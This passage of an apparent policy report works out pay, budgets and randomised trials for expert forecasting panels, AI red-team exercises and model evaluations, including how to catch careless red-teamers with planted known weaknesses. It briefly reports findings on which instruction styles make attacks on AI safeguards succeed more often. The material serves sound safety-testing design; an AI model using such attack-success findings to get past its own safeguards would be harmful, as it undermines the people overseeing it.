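The careless panelist earns the least in total but may earn the most per hour. At one hour per survey, they earn $2,200, or $183 an hour, while a strong panelist who works 48 hours earns $75 an hour. The accuracy payment can't fix this, so when reviewers reject a panelist's third set of reasons, the contract should end and the panelist should lose the February payment. Reading 480 sets of reasons at ten minutes each takes 80 hours, which costs $6,000 at $75 an hour. Running the AI model and settling the questions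 would cost another $6,000. The whole panel would then cost about $148,000 if the average member matches the model, and at most $188,000.

The funder shouldn't drop everyone who trails the model after one year, because with 60 independent questions, about one in five of the strong forecasters in the table would trail it through bad luck.

Recruiting a panel means inviting many more experts than it needs. Murphy and colleagues listed 4,013 experts for their survey, and 280 (7%) completed at least one round. At that rate, filling 40 places takes about 570 invitations.

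### Ten red-teamers for four weeks

Four weeks is long for this kind of work, as the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed generally lasted between thirty minutes and two weeks. Each red-teamer works 20 hours a week, spending eight hours on each of two assigned areas and four hours wherever they like. Over the month the team makes 80 searches of assigned areas. Seventy of these searches cover 50 areas, because two people separately search 20 of the areas.

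The other ten searches are tests, one per person, in which the red-teamer unknowingly attacks an old version of the safeguard with eight known weaknesses. A careful searcher with a 60% chance of finding each weakness will find at least two more than 99% of the time. A careless searcher with a 10% chance will find fewer than two 81% of the time. The contract states that one area is a test and that weaknesses found there earn no reward.

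Anyone who finds fewer than two has to show the judge their logs for the whole month, and the judge pays only for the searches the logs support. These are the likely earnings.

| Red-teamer | Fee | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: three serious weaknesses | $4,800 | $2,250 | $7,050 |
| Average: one serious weakness | $4,800 | $750 | $5,550 |
| Careful but finds nothing | $4,800 | Nothing | $4,800 |
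| Careless, fails the test, half the searches rejected | $2,400 | Nothing | $2,400 |

Minor weaknesses belong in the write-ups but earn no extra money, so nobody gains by sending in dozens of them. When two people search the same area and find the same serious weakness, both get the full reward, because the funder asked them to work separately.

The judge needs about 70 hours, 40 for the write-ups and 30 for perhaps 15 claims of a serious weakness. At $100 an hour, plus $1,000 for appeals, judging costs $8,000. The whole exercise should cost around $63,500 and can't exceed $86,000.

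A funder can also limit the cost of rewards by setting a fixed bounty for each target. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a paper about training AI models to resist instructions that conflict with higher-priority ones, describes a red team of 127 remote workers who each attacked ten targets. On top of base pay, the organisers offered a bounty on each target of $30 per assigned worker, so a typical target with 17 workers carried $510. The bounties could total at most $38,100, however many attacks worked. The workers made more attempts per task against the hardened models but succeeded less often.

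### One evaluation of a new model

Three evaluators work full time for eight weeks, 960 hours in all, at $150 an hour. The funder chooses them by lottery from an approved list, as a common fund would. The funder also buys $20,000 of access to the model, pays a second team $15,000 to repeat a fifth of the tests, and pays a second expert $4,800 to read the evidence for three days and write a separate opinion. With the bonus and $6,200 set aside for disputes, the budget is $200,000.

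The bonus is $10,000 minus $500 for each percentage point of difference between the team's test scores and the re-test scores. An average team that is off by two points earns $153,000 in total, and a strong team that is off by one point earns $153,500. A careless team that is off by twelve points but delivers every part of the report still earns $148,000.

Those totals are close together because the plan does not pay for the quality of the verdict, which nobody can score. The funder can protect quality by publishing the re-test beside the original scores, and by removing a team from the approved list if its scores differ from the re-test by more than ten points in two evaluations. Errors in either direction count, so the rule gives the team no reason to prefer a reassuring verdict.

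A team that leaves out an agreed part of the report doesn't get its last $48,000 until it supplies that part. A report with an inconclusive verdict still counts as complete.

### Contract terms that prevent disputes

The contract should include the scoring formula and, for each question, a data source and a backup. Murphy and colleagues warn that a data source may change or disappear before a question resolves. If both sources fail, the funder should cancel the question for everyone before anyone calculates scores, so that nobody can accuse it of cancelling questions that would have cost it money.

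In red-teaming, the instructions also affect what people can earn. In Feffer and colleagues' simulations with AI attackers, short and long instructions both led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones. Naming a broad type of harm or a very specific one also worked better than something in between. People may respond differently, but a funder who rewrites the instructions in week two may still change everyone's chances of success. The funder should fix the instructions at the start and publish them with the results.

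The contract should name the judge and a deputy, and pay both by the hour whatever they decide. Neither should manage the budget that pays the rewards. If the judge misses the 14-day deadline, the claim should count as accepted, because otherwise a funder short of money could avoid paying by delaying the decision.

One appeal per claim is enough. The participant gets 14 days to write a page explaining what the judge got wrong, and a second expert decides without seeing the first judge's reasons. If participants appeal a tenth of the 15 claims in the red-team plan and each appeal takes three hours, the appeals cost less than $500 in total.

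Participants should be free to use AI, but they should state which model they used and what it did. Disclosing AI use shouldn't reduce their pay, but anyone who doesn't disclose it should lose the payment for that piece of work. There is little evidence yet on whether such penalties work. A planned trial on the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments before running them, will randomly vary whether about 3,000 online workers face penalties for using AI and whether the survey has tools that make AI harder to use. The entry, last updated in May, gives no results.

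A plan that pays for null results has to define finished work. For a red-teamer, this could be eight logged hours, a list of the types of attack tried and one full transcript of each type. Payment should arrive as quickly as it does for a successful search.

The contract should state how much notice the funder must give before it cuts a rate. Sixty days is reasonable for a year-long panel. In a four-week exercise, the funder shouldn't cut rates at all.

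### Signs that a plan is going wrong

Extreme forecasts near a deadline may be honest, because a nearly certain event deserves a forecast of 97%. The funder should check how often such forecasts are wrong. If a panel makes 40 forecasts of 97% and six are wrong, when only one or two should be, some people are probably gambling. The most likely cause is a prize for the top few or a limit on losses that someone expects to reach. In the next contract, the funder should make pay change gradually around that cutoff. It can also limit editing of forecasts to a short period, as Murphy and colleagues do after each survey comes out.

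The first sign of too many small reports is that the judge uses up hours too quickly. If the judge in the red-team plan has spent 35 of the 70 hours by the end of week one, the funder should limit each person to two claims a week and ask them to choose their best. It should still apply the old rules when paying for claims already submitted. If the judge keeps rejecting claims as minor, the definition of "serious" is probably too vague, and adding a few examples of accepted and rejected claims should help more than lowering the reward.

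Copied reasoning is harder to interpret. A panel of 40 produces 780 pairs of answers to each question, and a simple program can find the pairs that share long passages. But both people may have taken the passage from the funder's briefing. Murphy and colleagues give all panelists the same background information, and acknowledge that this makes the panelists' forecasts less independent. The funder should ask both people to explain their reasons in a ten-minute call before accusing either of copying.

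Correlated errors are worth investigating even when nobody cheated. If the errors of any two panelists have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 40 forecasts is about as informative as the average of two independent ones. To reduce the correlation, the funder can give different background material to each half of the panel or recruit people who rely on other sources.

A drop in participation in the first month is normal. In Murphy and colleagues' survey, the number of experts completing a round fell by 23% after the first and by 4% after the second. A second large drop, or one concentrated in a single speciality, is a warning. The funder should track departures by field, since a panel can keep 34 of its 40 members and still lose all of its biologists.

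Specialists may also be missing from the start. About 18% of the people Murphy and colleagues invited worked at leading AI companies, but only 8% of those who responded did. Giving the company staff who responded more weight in the averages didn't change the main findings, but it can't recover the views of people who never answered. When specialists leave, the funder should ask each of them why and, depending on the answer, shorten the survey or offer them a separate, better-paid call.

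### Assigning pay at random

A funder can test whether accuracy pay works by assigning it at random. In the forecasting plan, half the panel would get a flat $1,000 in February and the other half would get the payment that depends on accuracy. An average panelist would expect $1,000 either way, paid on the same day. Drobot and colleagues matched earnings and dates like this in their study of inflation forecasts, so that any difference between the groups came from the link to accuracy. Both halves would answer the same questions, so an unusually difficult year would affect both equally.

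The trial has to be large enough to detect a difference of realistic size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the funder needs roughly

people in each group = 15.7 × (standard deviation of scores ÷ effect)²

Suppose forecasters' average Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, and the funder wants to detect an improvement of 0.02. The formula gives 98 people in each group, or about 100.

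A panel of 40, split into two groups of 20, has about a one in four chance of detecting the improvement. A significant result would also overstate the improvement, because with so few people the measured difference has to be at least about 0.031 to count as significant, one and a half times the true effect. Five funders with panels of 40 could settle the question together if they used the same forecasting questions, scoring and two payment schemes. Randomising would cost them almost nothing, since expected pay is the same in both groups.

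The real effect may well be smaller than 0.02. With $100 prizes for five people in each incentive group, Karger and colleagues found that average accuracy improved by 0.18 standard deviations under the proper scoring rule and by 0.12 under reciprocal scoring. Reliably detecting the first effect takes about 485 people per group, and the second takes about 1,090. But the prizes averaged only a little over a dollar per participant, so $1,000 that depends on accuracy might have a larger effect, at least on people who have time to do more research.

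Karger and colleagues also listed in advance which participants they would exclude, such as anyone who finished in under 15 minutes. They removed 195 of 1,479 people under those rules. Funders who pool their trials need to agree on one such list in advance, because a funder who chooses exclusions after seeing the scores can produce almost any small effect.

The funder can reduce the number of people needed by adjusting for each person's accuracy in the first three months, before the two payment schemes begin. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that people who forecast one study well tend to forecast others well, so early scores give some information about later ones. If the correlation between early and later scores is 0.5, the number needed in each group falls from 98 to about 74.

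The other method is to put everyone on each scheme for six months, in random order, as the tree-planting experiment did with days. About 40 people would be enough if a person's scores in the two halves have a correlation of 0.6, and about 70 if the correlation is 0.3. With only 30 questions in each half, luck makes the lower correlation more plausible. This design also assumes, contrary to the theory of crowding out, that six months of accuracy pay doesn't change how people work afterwards.

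Another problem is that panelists may talk to each other, so those on accuracy pay may share what they learn with the others. The funder can instead assign whole panels to one scheme, but this takes more people. If differences between panels of 40 account for 5% of the variation in scores, the trial needs roughly 290 people in each group, or more than seven panels.

### Testing who joins

Randomly assigning pay after people have joined shows how it affects their effort. To learn how pay affects who joins, the funder has to vary the offer in the invitation. The trial on the AEA RCT Registry does both, varying base pay between the listings that workers see before signing up and the bonus from person to person.

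A single funder can run a rough version of this test, because recruiting 40 forecasters takes hundreds of invitations anyway. With 300 invitations at each of two fees, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the acceptance rate from 7% to 14%. Detecting a rise from 7% to 10% would take about 1,350 invitations at each fee. The funder should also compare the specialities of those who accept, since a higher fee could attract more people but none of the missing specialists.

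### Trials of expert pay so far

The best trials of expert pay are still the peer-review experiments at the *Journal of Public Economics* and *Critical Care Medicine*. A foundation that sends out evaluation reports for comment could easily copy *Critical Care Medicine*'s alternating two-week blocks.

Forecasting researchers have long used random assignment, but mostly to test things other than pay. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency, randomly assigned its forecasters to different working conditions. Its best methods of combining forecasts did 60% better than the simple average of forecasts from a control group whose members worked alone and without training. That gap reflects both the working conditions and the methods of combining forecasts, but the project shows that a serious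 tournament can include experiments.

The Forecasting Research Institute is running experiments on how best to reward forecasts that it can score only against other people's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues say the results will decide which method their panel uses. The panel already pays accuracy prizes, but it doesn't seem to have a randomly chosen group that isn't offered them.

The Social Science Prediction Platform could easily run a trial, because it recruits academics in batches and already scores their forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt analysed 53,298 forecasts from its first 100 projects and found that a panel of motivated repeat forecasters, presumably the paid one, was more accurate than other users, though repeat forecasters in general were not. The pay may have made the panel's members more careful, or more careful people may have joined. The platform could find out by offering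 a random half of its next intake the $300 accuracy bonus and the rest a flat $150, the same expected sum.

Testing pay for red-teamers also takes large trials. Suppose bigger rewards raise the average number of serious weaknesses each person finds from 1 to 1.5. Even if red-teamers' results differed only by luck, a trial would need about 80 people, or eight teams of ten, in each group to detect the increase. Differences in skill would raise that number.

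Varying the reward between targets is cheaper. *IH-Challenge* made 1,270 assignments of workers to targets, all at $30. Offering $15 on a random half and $45 on the rest would have cost about the same in total, and would have let the organisers compare how hard the same people tried at each price. Some workers would have moved their effort from the lower-paid targets to the higher-paid ones, though, so the comparison would overstate how much extra effort a higher reward buys overall.

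Trials of evaluators' pay are the hardest to run, because there are so few evaluations. A fund that commissioned 20 a year and randomly added the accuracy bonus to ten of them could detect only effects of about 1.25 standard deviations or more. It would learn more by re-testing part of every evaluation, starting in the first year before it offers any bonus, and recording how much each team's scores differ from the re-test.
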